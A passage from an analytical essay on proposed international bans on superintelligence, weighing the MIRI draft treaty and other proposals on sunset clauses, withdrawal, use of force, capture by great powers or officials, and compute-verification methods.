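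Barnett answers that AI is different because it keeps getting cheaper to build. He concluded from estimates of the human brain's computation that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which is also the ceiling in the MIRI draft. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two to three years. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, three and a half halvings would cancel the increase within about a decade. He concludes that only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he says he is uncertain. He also worries that the habits of such a state would survive the pause, as some political attitudes in eastern Germany have outlived communism.

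Barnett's calculation assumes that hardware keeps improving during the pause, which the MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research are meant to prevent. The more common objection is that people would give up the ban before it led to totalitarianism. One commenter on his essay argued that nations would almost certainly rather resume AI development than accept totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies. Alexander thinks it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship here. He argues that treaties usually fail because governments refuse to sign them or don't carry them out, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops.

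Experience with COVID-19 mostly supports Alexander, since voters and even Chinese protesters helped end restrictions they felt every day. But they knew most infected people survived. A public that expected superintelligence to kill everyone might accept much tighter restrictions for longer.

### How the current proposals would end

The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift its restrictions once several conditions are met:

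- Researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments can control misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop the technology cautiously.

Governments might also require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and other problems before lifting the ban. These conditions are sensible, but they appear only in the explanation of the plan. The treaty's articles on revision and duration contain no test for ending the ban. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but lifting the ban would require the consensus of the Executive Council.

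The first condition is hard to meet. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in very capable systems, where humanity could not recover from a failure. But while the ban lasts, researchers can demonstrate success only on weaker systems. A cautious government could always say that this proved nothing about superintelligence, and it might be right. The additional conditions are hard to meet for a different reason. People will still be arguing about unemployment and concentrated power in a hundred years, with or without AI.

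In the United States, a later Congress could repeal the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose, as it could any other law. Their pause on other advanced AI would end once the new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That condition is much easier to check than whether alignment has been solved, since anyone can see whether an agency has published its rules, but meeting it would be little evidence that advanced AI is safe. An agency friendly to the industry could write weak rules quickly, and a hostile one could take years or write rules that no company could satisfy. Barnett cites American nuclear power as an example of the second outcome. Building a reactor remained legal, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly, he argues, because regulators kept tightening their requirements.

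### Should a ban lapse unless governments renew it?

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Without one, a law continues until someone repeals it. When several parties must agree, this difference can matter more than what any of them wants. Suppose the United States and China review an AI ban every three years, and at each review each government has a 10% chance of wanting to end it, independently of the other and of earlier reviews. If both must agree to repeal the ban, it has about a 90% chance of surviving ten reviews over thirty years. If both must agree to renew it, that chance is about 12%.

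- If ending the ban takes both governments, the chance of this at any review is 1%, and the ban has about a 90% chance of lasting thirty years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).
- If renewing it takes both governments, they must make twenty favourable decisions between them, and its chance is about 12% (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

In practice the two governments would look at the same evidence and bargain. If they always agreed, the rule would make no difference, and the chance would be 35% either way (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). So the rule matters most when relations are bad, which is also when a lapse would be most dangerous.

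Some temporary arms control treaties have become permanent, and others have lapsed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, could be extended only once, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. If an AI ban lapsed in this way, a race could follow, and companies that knew the date in advance could prepare for it. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips, which would at least limit how many were available when the ban ended.

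Sunset clauses on national emergency powers have worked best when someone other than the holder of the powers had to renew them. The American one-year limit has achieved little because presidents renew their own emergencies. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a proposed bill, would end each emergency after thirty days unless Congress extended it. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, The Preamble reports, but the full House never voted on it. By contrast, Congress had to renew Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress did so several times, but the 2015 deadline helped reformers end bulk collection, and Congress let the section expire in March 2020.

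Negotiators could keep the limits on training in force until repealed and put sunset clauses only on the most intrusive powers, such as tracking researchers or stationing auditors in companies. Enforcers would then have to show regularly that they still needed those powers, and losing one would not legalise superintelligence. But each lapse would make the ban harder to enforce, so this arrangement would offer less protection from AI than permanent powers would.

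The MIRI draft already has one sunset clause of this kind, under which urgent changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. But the draft does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again on the thirty-first day, much as Sisi kept declaring new emergencies. Either government could veto the repeated change, but the thirty-day rule is supposed to end the change without either having to act. The draft could prevent this with one more sentence, forbidding the Director-General to repeat a lapsed change without the Council's approval.

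## Can states be free to leave without the ban failing?

Under the MIRI draft, any party may withdraw. If a party that left could then build superintelligence, its departure alone could defeat the ban. If the remaining members stopped it by force, the ban would depend on coercing governments that no longer consent to it or never did.

Most treaties can survive a departure. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer gives the example of Iceland, which left the international whaling convention in 1992, helped to found a rival organisation and rejoined in 2002. While Iceland was away, the convention still protected whales from the remaining members. An AI ban could not survive the loss of a capable member so easily. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only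 the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How states normally leave treaties

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5%) had lost a member this way. Most exit clauses require only advance notice. Arms control treaties often require a reason as well, but the departing government decides whether its reason is good enough.

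A member may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and describe the events. Daniel Joyner argues in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that other governments may criticise this decision but cannot overrule it, as long as the departing state acts in good faith. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush cited general changes in the world since 1972 rather than a particular event. Russia did not dispute the United States' right to leave.

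Governments have a good reason to write such permissive clauses, because they join more readily, and may accept deeper commitments, if they know they can leave. But Helfer points out that they also have less reason to invest in an agreement that their partners may abandon. Omitting a withdrawal clause doesn't reliably solve this. The UN Charter has none, but Indonesia left in 1965. It came back the following year, and the UN treated the episode as a temporary absence. A country that left an AI ban for a year or two might do irreversible harm before it came back.

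### North Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty

North Korea is the only country that has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 but suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would be out the next day, because only one day of the old notice remained, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The head of the IAEA replied that leaving takes three months. Three months later, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). Joyner agrees with the legal scholar Masahiko Asada that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, despite any defects in the notice.

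The legal question mattered because North Korea had agreed to inspections only while it belonged to the treaty. But the inspectors had already left, and the UN Security Council did nothing about the withdrawal itself. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, written before North Korea's first nuclear test, warned that this inaction sent a dangerous message to other states thinking of leaving. The Council imposed binding sanctions only after that test, in 2006.

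Scher and colleagues cite those sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left. But the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had accepted when it joined the UN in 1991. Unless the Council backed it, a coalition enforcing an AI ban would claim authority over some states that had never accepted that authority. The sanctions also failed to stop the weapons programme, so Scher and colleagues conclude that an AI ban needs higher barriers to withdrawal.

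### What a departing state would have to give up

Article XV of the MIRI draft has the same "extraordinary events" clause as the nuclear treaty but requires twelve months' notice instead of three.

During those twelve months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move every chip cluster above the 16-H100 limit out of the country, to a place under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable the chips. The same applies to advanced chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these demands go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence.

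A state might give notice of withdrawal but keep its chips. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, explains that withdrawing without meeting a treaty's conditions has no effect, so the state remains a party and may be in breach. If surrendering the chips is only a duty that accompanies withdrawal, as Joyner thinks the notice period is in the nuclear treaty, the state would have left the treaty but would be responsible for the violation. Its legal status would make little difference to its safety, because the draft allows force against both parties and non-parties.

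The rule would be much harder to apply to the two governments that run the ban. The Council decides by consensus, so if China gave notice that it was leaving, it would still have a say in where its own chips went until its last day as a member. If it refused to give them up, the United States could attack only at the risk of nuclear war. In practice, Article XV would bind countries that the great powers can safely threaten, and the ban would last only as long as both of those powers wanted it.

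Scher and colleagues suggest some stronger barriers that they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- Every new chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Countries could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

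Chips that need a licence to run would reduce the need for bombing and could work even against a great power. They would also give whoever controlled the licences a new means of coercion. If hospitals, banks and power grids ran on these chips, a government that could refuse the licences could extract concessions unrelated to AI without using military force.

### When other states could use force

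Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that a government, company or other group is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks, seizing chip clusters, and launching military strikes on AI hardware and the facilities that support it. The party does not need the Council's permission beforehand, although the Council reviews each action.

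The article allows force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Normally, a government must first try measures such as trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement of its targets, its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for regime change, taking resources or annexing territory, and it must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over a measured action.

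Each of these limits leaves the attacker some leeway. It may skip the milder measures in an emergency and delay its statement until security permits. It has to spare civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The article prohibits permanent but not temporary occupation. Evidence would often be incomplete, and the draft's presumption that unauthorised training is aimed at superintelligence would make an attack easier to justify.

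The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike before an imminent attack, but training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree among themselves to tolerate such strikes, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined, and that country would have made no promise not to strike back.

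Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that written rules at least make abuse easier to identify. The strikes on Iran support the first claim, since the nuclear treaty did not authorise them. But a treaty that declares such attacks legitimate in advance would reduce the diplomatic backlash against them.

### In what sense would such a state have left?

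A state that completed the withdrawal process under Article XV would leave the organisation but still be subject to the prohibition. It would no longer have to admit inspectors, report on its researchers or help enforce the ban elsewhere. It would also lose its right to raise complaints with the Council, its invitation to review conferences and its supply of AI chips. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states explicitly that only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

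For someone worried about tyranny, though, the right to leave matters mainly as protection against an authority that extends its power beyond AI. Suppose the Council demanded that members censor newspapers that criticised the ban. A government could leave, and the draft would give nobody the right to attack it over its newspapers. But it would first have to surrender most of its AI hardware, and the more its economy depended on AI, the more demands it would tolerate before leaving.

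Negotiators could make this protection easier to use by allowing states to leave part of the agreement. By default, a state leaves a whole treaty or none of it, but as Helfer notes, the parties can agree otherwise. Negotiators could also spread the rules over several treaties, which *A Draft of a Treaty* predicts will happen anyway. A government could then reject foreign auditors or the tracking of its scientists but keep its chips and remain bound by the limits on training. However, those limits depend on the research ban to stay effective, so if many states opted out of the research rules, the others would have to tighten the hardware rules or accept more risk.

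### The chance of at least one failure

A ban without Article XII would avoid most of these problems but would be more likely to fail. Suppose n actors, whether governments or companies beyond their governments' control, could each build superintelligence in secret or in open defiance, and each has a chance q of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the ban survives T years only if all of them hold back, or fail, in every year. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

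P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − q)^(nT)

With ten actors and a q of 0.5%, the chance of failure over thirty years is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. The two inputs are invented but not extreme, since they give a failure rate of about 5% a year, somewhat below the rate at which new countries have built nuclear weapons since 1970.

| Yearly chance for each of ten actors | Failure within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
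|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |

Enforcement lowers q in two ways, by stopping projects and by discouraging people from starting them. If each actor has a 2% chance a year of starting a project and the others stop three projects in four, q is 0.5%. If they stop nineteen in twenty, q is 0.1%, and the thirty-year risk falls from 78% to 26%. To reach 0.01% just by stopping projects, they would have to stop 199 in every 200. Catching the last few would probably require the most intrusive searches and the greatest readiness to use force, so the ban with the lowest risk of failure would pose the greatest danger to liberty.

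Harsh enforcement can also backfire. Scher warns that a government that expects inspectors to collect its chips in a year may use that year to set up a secret data centre. The same could happen during the twelve months' notice under Article XV, or whenever a government feared that the others would attack it on weak evidence.

The formula treats the actors as independent, but they would all watch the same research and, to some extent, share the same fears. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments everywhere take the danger seriously, which makes q 0.1%, and a 20% chance that they don't, which makes it 2.1%. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a failure within thirty years drops from 78% to about 41%. Failures would then be concentrated in the case where governments don't take the danger seriously. In the extreme case, where all ten either hold back or break out together, the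 risk is only 14%, the same as for a single actor.

Exits could also be correlated in a more harmful way, through imitation. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left and raced towards superintelligence, others might follow. This would not change the chance of a first failure, but it would make that failure much worse, because the remaining members would no longer be united against one violator. A few treaties account for many of the withdrawals in Helfer's data, and he infers that states sometimes leave treaties in groups.

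### Could a looser ban be good enough?

A ban that will probably fail within thirty years may still be worth having. At a combined failure rate of 5% a year, it would last about twenty years on average. If the purpose is to give researchers time to make AI safe, governments could accept some risk of failure and use much less force. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially compared with the present race. They doubt it would be enough, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. If it takes fifty years, a twenty-year ban may only postpone the catastrophe.

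Members could also make staying more attractive. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible benefits. The nuclear treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power for a similar reason, and its history suggests that such promises have to be kept. Joyner reports that Iranian officials began to question their membership because they believed Western governments were denying Iran those benefits. States also have less reason to leave an agreement they can change from within. The companion draft gives every party a vote in a general conference and fills ten of the fifteen council seats by election, whereas the MIRI draft leaves decisions to Washington and Beijing. But states with such influence might use the threat of leaving to demand ever larger rewards.

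Leaving a treaty has drawbacks for a state even when nobody punishes it. Averell Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that leaving damages relations with the other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. This might deter a trading nation with many partners, but it would do little to deter a government that was already isolated or one that expected superintelligence to make it independent.

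A third possibility is a coalition that denies outsiders chips and chip-making equipment but never attacks them. This resembles Miotti's proposal, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain, it could hold back most countries for years. It would also be far less threatening to a state that wanted to leave for reasons unconnected with AI. The coalition would still have to act against smugglers, and Scher suggests borrowing the methods that governments use to stop intelligence staff from defecting, which could restrict where AI researchers may travel. (The MIRI draft would, on the other hand, offer asylum to whistleblowers.)

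Denying chips works best against countries that couldn't have built superintelligence soon anyway. It does much less against China, which makes its own chips, or against a government with a large hidden stock. The coalition would also have to decide what to do about an advanced project that sanctions could not stop. A promise never to attack would not be very credible if members believed the project might kill everyone. They could still restrict force to such projects, whereas the draft also allows it against violations of its hardware and research limits that aim at superintelligence. The narrower rule would give smaller states more security, but the coalition would have to wait longer before using force, and that might be too late.

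### Would leaders who fear AI want to leave?

Defenders of a ban think this overstates the problem, because nobody who understands superintelligence would want to build it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a race to superintelligence is a race to suicide. It points out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. On this view, a government that suspected a rival of cheating would want to expose the rival and stop its project, and would have no reason to cheat too.

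The dilemma would largely disappear if every leader were certain that superintelligence would kill them. The argument is much weaker if leaders think the danger is serious but uncertain. Scher and colleagues themselves report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. A dictator might expect an even chance of losing power and his life if he obeys the ban. He thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise save him. If he cares only about himself and expects no attack, building it raises his chance of survival from 50% to 90%. He would prefer to comply only if he put the risk of extinction above 50%.

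*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that some government might see the odds this way and gamble. It answers that an alliance of great powers could deter such a government, by war if necessary. Shared fear of AI would then reduce the number of states that need coercing, but the ban would still rely on force for the rest. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article is more pessimistic. It expects governments to treat AI as essential to their survival, and it expects a freeze to collapse as soon as one government suspects another of cheating. That would follow if governments feared falling behind more than they feared AI itself.

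Leaders would also have to keep believing that advanced AI is dangerous. If ten governments each changed leaders every six years, about fifty people would hold power over thirty years, and nearly all of them would have to be convinced. The longer the ban worked, the less evidence of danger they would see. Some might think that researchers had solved alignment while others still doubted it. A government that left for that reason could be sincere and even right, but under Article XII the others could attack it just as they could attack a reckless one.

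## Who could capture the authority, and what do published proposals do about it?

An authority that can hold governments to a ban they want to leave would be worth capturing. Nora Belrose writes in *AI pause will likely backfire* that enforcing a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. To judge that risk, we need to ask who the tyrant would be. The great powers that run the authority could use it as a cartel against everyone else. Its Director-General or staff could escape the control of the governments that appointed them. Or national governments could use their duties under the ban against their own opponents.

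Anyone who tried this would need money, force, information and legal authority. Under the MIRI draft, the three groups would start from very different positions:

| | United States and China together | Director-General | A national government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Already pay the regular budget | Depends on the two powers | Has its own taxes |
| Force | Two of the strongest armies in the world | None | Has its own police |
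| Information | Receive everything the inspectors collect | Holds the registers but has no spies | Tracks its own chips and researchers |
| Legal authority | Can amend the agreement | Can make urgent changes for thirty days | Must pass and enforce a ban at home |
| Main obstacle | They have to agree | Vetoes, recall and lack of force | Courts and voters, where they have any say |

### A cartel of great powers

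If Washington and Beijing wanted to protect their own AI companies from competition, they could start without amending the agreement. Their inspectors could refuse to approve any supervised training run without giving reasons. Even a sale of AI chipmaking equipment between two members in good standing needs the Council's consensus, so ASML could not deliver such a machine to a factory in Germany unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. The Council could also cap world production of AI chips, while the Director-General exempted American and Chinese projects from the training limits.

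The United States or China could do some of this without forming a cartel. Either government can refuse a training run or veto a decision of the Technical Body by itself, so China could hold up Japanese projects until Japan made concessions on something else. The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but they leave third countries dependent on the approval of both.

If the two powers wanted more, they could rewrite the agreement. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. Other members may suggest changes, but they have no vote and the Council can ignore them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed several provisions, a majority of members must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and it must then be ratified. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could extend the ban to encryption software or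 delete the rule against using force for regime change. Scher and colleagues chose a small Council so that it could respond quickly to new technology, and they expect the consensus requirement to prevent rash changes. Requiring consensus is reasonable if the main danger is that one power acts rashly, but it doesn't prevent a change that both powers want.

The Council also judges its own members. It reviews every Protective Action, but it needs consensus to act on an abuse, and the draft has no rule that a member must stand aside from its own case. The United States could therefore apparently block a finding that an American air strike was unjustified. Challenge inspections have the same weakness. Each country has to accept up to 20 a year, but the Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could refuse to approve any inspection of themselves. The Chemical Weapons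 Convention, the model for these inspections, works the other way round. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its council vote within twelve hours to stop it. (Even this rule has had little practical test, since no government appears ever to have requested such an inspection.)

Great powers have previously misused an alliance formed against a common danger. In 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to act together if France threatened the peace again. Five years later, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to put down revolutions in other countries, and in 1821 Austrian troops restored the king of Naples to absolute power. But Britain refused to support them, and within a few years the other three had split over the Greek revolt against Ottoman rule.

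If that is any guide, such a cartel would be easier to start than to hold together. The United States and China have less in common than three conservative monarchies did. Their partnership would also have to survive American elections, and the Senate might object to amendments it had never approved. These obstacles are political, and the draft adds almost no others. A lasting cartel would control AI hardware, not other countries' schools or newspapers. But it could use the hardware as leverage over those countries, and the leverage would grow as their economies came to depend on AI.

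### A Director-General who escapes control

The Director-General would have a much harder task. The Technical Body has no troops or intelligence service, and either of the governments that fund it could stop paying. Scher and colleagues thought an intelligence service would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments that fear superintelligence will spy on each other anyway. The Technical Body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments.

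That last rule matters because secrets can keep an official in office. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in 1972, partly because presidents feared what he had in his files. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The MIRI draft is stricter, allowing a Director-General at most two four-year terms. The Director-General would also have few secrets from the two governments that matter most, but the other members would know much less because the draft doesn't entitle them to the same information.

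In practice, great powers have posed more of a threat to the heads of inspectorates than the reverse. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. It accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its dues. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he had already been replaced.

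The MIRI draft would make such a dismissal harder, though perhaps unintentionally. The Council can recall the Director-General, but this seems to require consensus. A Director-General backed by either China or the United States could therefore finish the term over the other's objection. The Director-General would still depend on that backing, which could make the Technical Body an instrument of one power. The damage would be limited because the other power could still veto the body's decisions and block a second term.

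The Director-General can make urgent changes to the limits, which can recur every thirty days, order developers to pause a training run, and publish detailed test results if this might reduce the risk of extinction. The power to publish could help against a cartel, since a Director-General could use it to warn the public about a dangerous project that both governments were hiding. But the Director-General can also create and disband divisions, including Legal and Compliance, the nearest thing the Technical Body has to an internal watchdog. The proposal could easily add a sentence protecting that division.

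The greatest danger on this route comes from software that could switch off chips remotely. The draft lists such mechanisms among the ways to verify chip use, and the Council could use them if it cannot verify compliance. The Council would give the order, but technicians would have to hold the cryptographic keys needed to carry it out. Staff who could use those keys without anyone else's approval would have a form of force after all. Governments could prevent this by splitting the keys among themselves, so that a shutdown command needed signatures from several governments.

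### National governments that use the ban against opponents

National governments already have police, courts and prisons, so they would need the authority only as an excuse. A government that wanted to silence a critical university department might proceed as follows:

1. It passes the law against restricted research that the agreement requires.
2. It gives an agency the task of watching researchers in neighbouring fields.
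3. The agency accuses the department of restricted research, searches its offices and keeps the evidence secret for security reasons.
4. The government tells foreign critics that it is carrying out an international obligation.

The search powers would be broad. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that authorities examine sales records, interview technicians, monitor electricity use and run sting operations, posing as buyers or sellers of hardware. They also suggest that national leaders promote reporting concealed chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. Most of these are ordinary police methods and make sense for finding chips. But the draft has no rule that police may use what they find only to enforce the ban, so an officer who searched a newspaper's offices for chips and found a list of its sources could keep it.

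The articles contain a few protections besides the exemption for research on particular applications. National penalties must be proportionate to the violation, and researchers can ask the Technical Body whether their work is restricted. A scientist could show a favourable answer to a judge, although the draft doesn't oblige national courts to follow it.

Whistleblowers get much stronger protection. Members must not punish them, must void contracts that silence them, and must offer them and their families asylum. But this protection covers only people who report violations of the agreement or other activities that seriously risk human extinction. Spying on journalists under the pretext of looking for chips violates no article, so an official who exposed it would probably not qualify. If a member did punish someone who qualified, the case would go to the Council, where the United States and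 China could again block findings against themselves. Researchers interviewed by American and Chinese officials might also be afraid to speak, because their own government may send someone to listen.

The draft by Scher and colleagues provides no court, no appeal for individuals and no protection of speech. A member can complain about another member, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer within five days. If this doesn't resolve the complaint, the Council decides. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets governments take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft leaves this out. Including it would have done little for individuals, since only states can be parties to that court's cases.

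Speech needs explicit protection because governments would have to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. In the United States, the law on nuclear secrets makes some information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to classified documents. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a law violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues cite this as precedent and acknowledge that the question is unresolved. They also mention that the United States restricted the spread of encryption under its arms-export rules until 1996. Governments wrote those rules with foreign armies in mind, but dissidents also use encryption to keep their messages private.

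Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency to guard against abuse where the ban expands a government's power at home. The draft applies all three to some extent between states, through joint inspections, precise limits on computing and a duty to explain an attack in public. It applies them much less to how a government treats its own citizens, which it mostly leaves to national law. National law may be enough in a country with independent courts, but it offers people in China or Iran hardly any protection.

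Arms control treaties can include legal limits on inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it gives inspectors access, and the American law that implements it requires a warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner refuses consent. The MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours and has no clause like the Convention's. Negotiators could add one, and could also make it a violation of the agreement to use information collected for the ban for any other purpose. These rules would bind governments whose courts enforce treaties and would make the excuse in the fourth step above less convincing, though the worst governments would ignore the rules or refuse to accept them.

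### How other proposals divide power

The companion draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spreads power much more widely. Its general conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the fifteen council members. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but they have no veto. Eight votes are enough to order a challenge inspection, and ten to appoint or recall the Director-General. All members contribute to the budget.

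To illustrate the effect of the change, suppose each council member independently has a 30% chance of supporting an abusive measure. Two governments that must agree would adopt it 9% of the time (0.3^2), and a majority of fifteen would adopt it about 5% of the time. Now suppose that one member has already abused its powers, and every other member has a 70% chance of voting to condemn it. The abuser can always block condemnation in a council that requires consensus, but a majority of fifteen would condemn it about 91% of the time.

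Whether majority voting looks better on both counts depends on how likely each member is to support the abuse. If that chance is 50%, perhaps because a recent accident has frightened everyone, a majority of fifteen would adopt it half the time, while two governments that must both agree would adopt it a quarter of the time. These figures assume that members decide independently, which they don't. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that countries receive on average 59% more American aid while they hold a temporary seat. A rich government could try to buy votes on an AI council too. It might not need many, because only ten members have to be present, and six of those ten could make a change to the training limits permanent.

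The bigger problem is that the United States and China might never join a body that could outvote them on inspections of their own territory. They accepted this risk in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they had much less to lose then. Scher and colleagues concentrated power in the MIRI draft partly because both governments would have to want the agreement.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older draft that Miotti worked on with Akash Wasil, left most of these choices open. It set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as the MIRI draft. The treaty would have come into force once two countries had ratified it, and members would then have negotiated the creation of an international agency. Miotti now argues for a ban without a global regulator, so the proposal is mainly of historical interest.

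The 2023 treaty's agency would have enforced the treaty, adjusted the limits on training, researched highly powerful AI and decided whether it was safe to lift the moratorium. Officials with all these powers could have exempted themselves from the limits they imposed on everyone else. The MIRI draft is safer in this respect because its Technical Body tests other people's models and develops verification methods but has no mission to research advanced AI of its own. The 2023 treaty would also have banned the possession and use of models above the ceiling, as well as their development. Dozens of models now exceed that ceiling, and people have downloaded copies of some of them, so police would have had a reason to search private computers. The MIRI draft lets people keep using these models, which avoids giving governments that pretext.

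Al Ramiah and colleagues designed a set of controls on computing, which they call a "Compute Pause Button", rather than a complete treaty, and they leave open who would govern. Their plan includes some of the most intrusive monitoring in these proposals. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of customers who wanted large amounts of computing, log their use and report suspicious activity. Companies could also check customers against the UN Security Council's sanctions list, so someone the Council had wrongly listed, as it did Youssef Nada, could lose access to computing as well as to his bank account. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that governments could restrict the electricity or internet connections of people and organisations that break the rules on chips, and losing an internet connection would be close to a ban for a newspaper or political party.

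| | MIRI draft (2025) | Miotti's treaty (2023) | Compute Pause Button (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | United States and China, by consensus | The members, with an agency to follow | Open; one option is a council under the G7, OECD or UN |
| Who can change the rules | The Council alone | No amendment clause, but the agency adjusts the limits | Regulators revise the limits with expert advice |
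| Court or appeal | None; the Council decides disputes | None; governments negotiate | Depends on the laws that set it up |
| Limits on surveillance | Mostly protect state and business secrets | Preamble supports methods that preserve privacy | Private chip checks, but identity-linked logs of large cloud users |
| End date | None | None, but the agency may lift the ban | Meant to be temporary |
| Limits on force | Last resort, necessary and proportionate | No clause on force; members report suspects to the Security Council | Relies on fines, seizures, sanctions and refused licences |

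ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) is unusual in proposing an international tribunal alongside the regulator. A tribunal would make it harder for great powers to judge their own conduct, but it would help a wrongly accused researcher only if individuals as well as governments could bring cases.

### Checks that reveal only violations

Ideally, inspectors at a data centre would learn only whether someone had broken the rules. Then they could not pass a company's secrets to its competitors or a hospital's records to the police. Engineers have proposed several ways to come close to this.

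Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design in which each AI chip sits in a sealed, tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor counts the operations that go into each intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt, which stays with the result when it moves to another chip. Anyone can then add up the receipts to find out how much computing went into the finished model. A hospital that had trained a model with 10^21 FLOP could prove it had stayed below the limit of 10^22 without showing anyone a patient's file.

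Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes another approach, based on spot checks. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run and later have to show that it leads to those snapshots. Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the work. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 pieces of work, and 1,000 of them are false because they conceal a forbidden run. If inspectors rerun 300 pieces chosen at random, or 0.3% of the work, the chance that they miss every false one is about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). They could rerun the pieces on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match.

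Neither method finds chips that nobody has declared, and a developer might split a large run into many small ones that each stay under the limit. Nor are they ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues collected estimates of how long each kind of control would take to develop:

| Control | What it does | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed supervising processor | Counts operations and enforces limits | Several years | May need new chips or difficult retrofits |
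| Offline licence | Stops a chip once it has used up its allowance | Under a year in a simple form | Skilled attackers could bypass it or forge licences |
| Network limits | Keep chips from working together in large groups | Under a year | New methods train models over slow connections |
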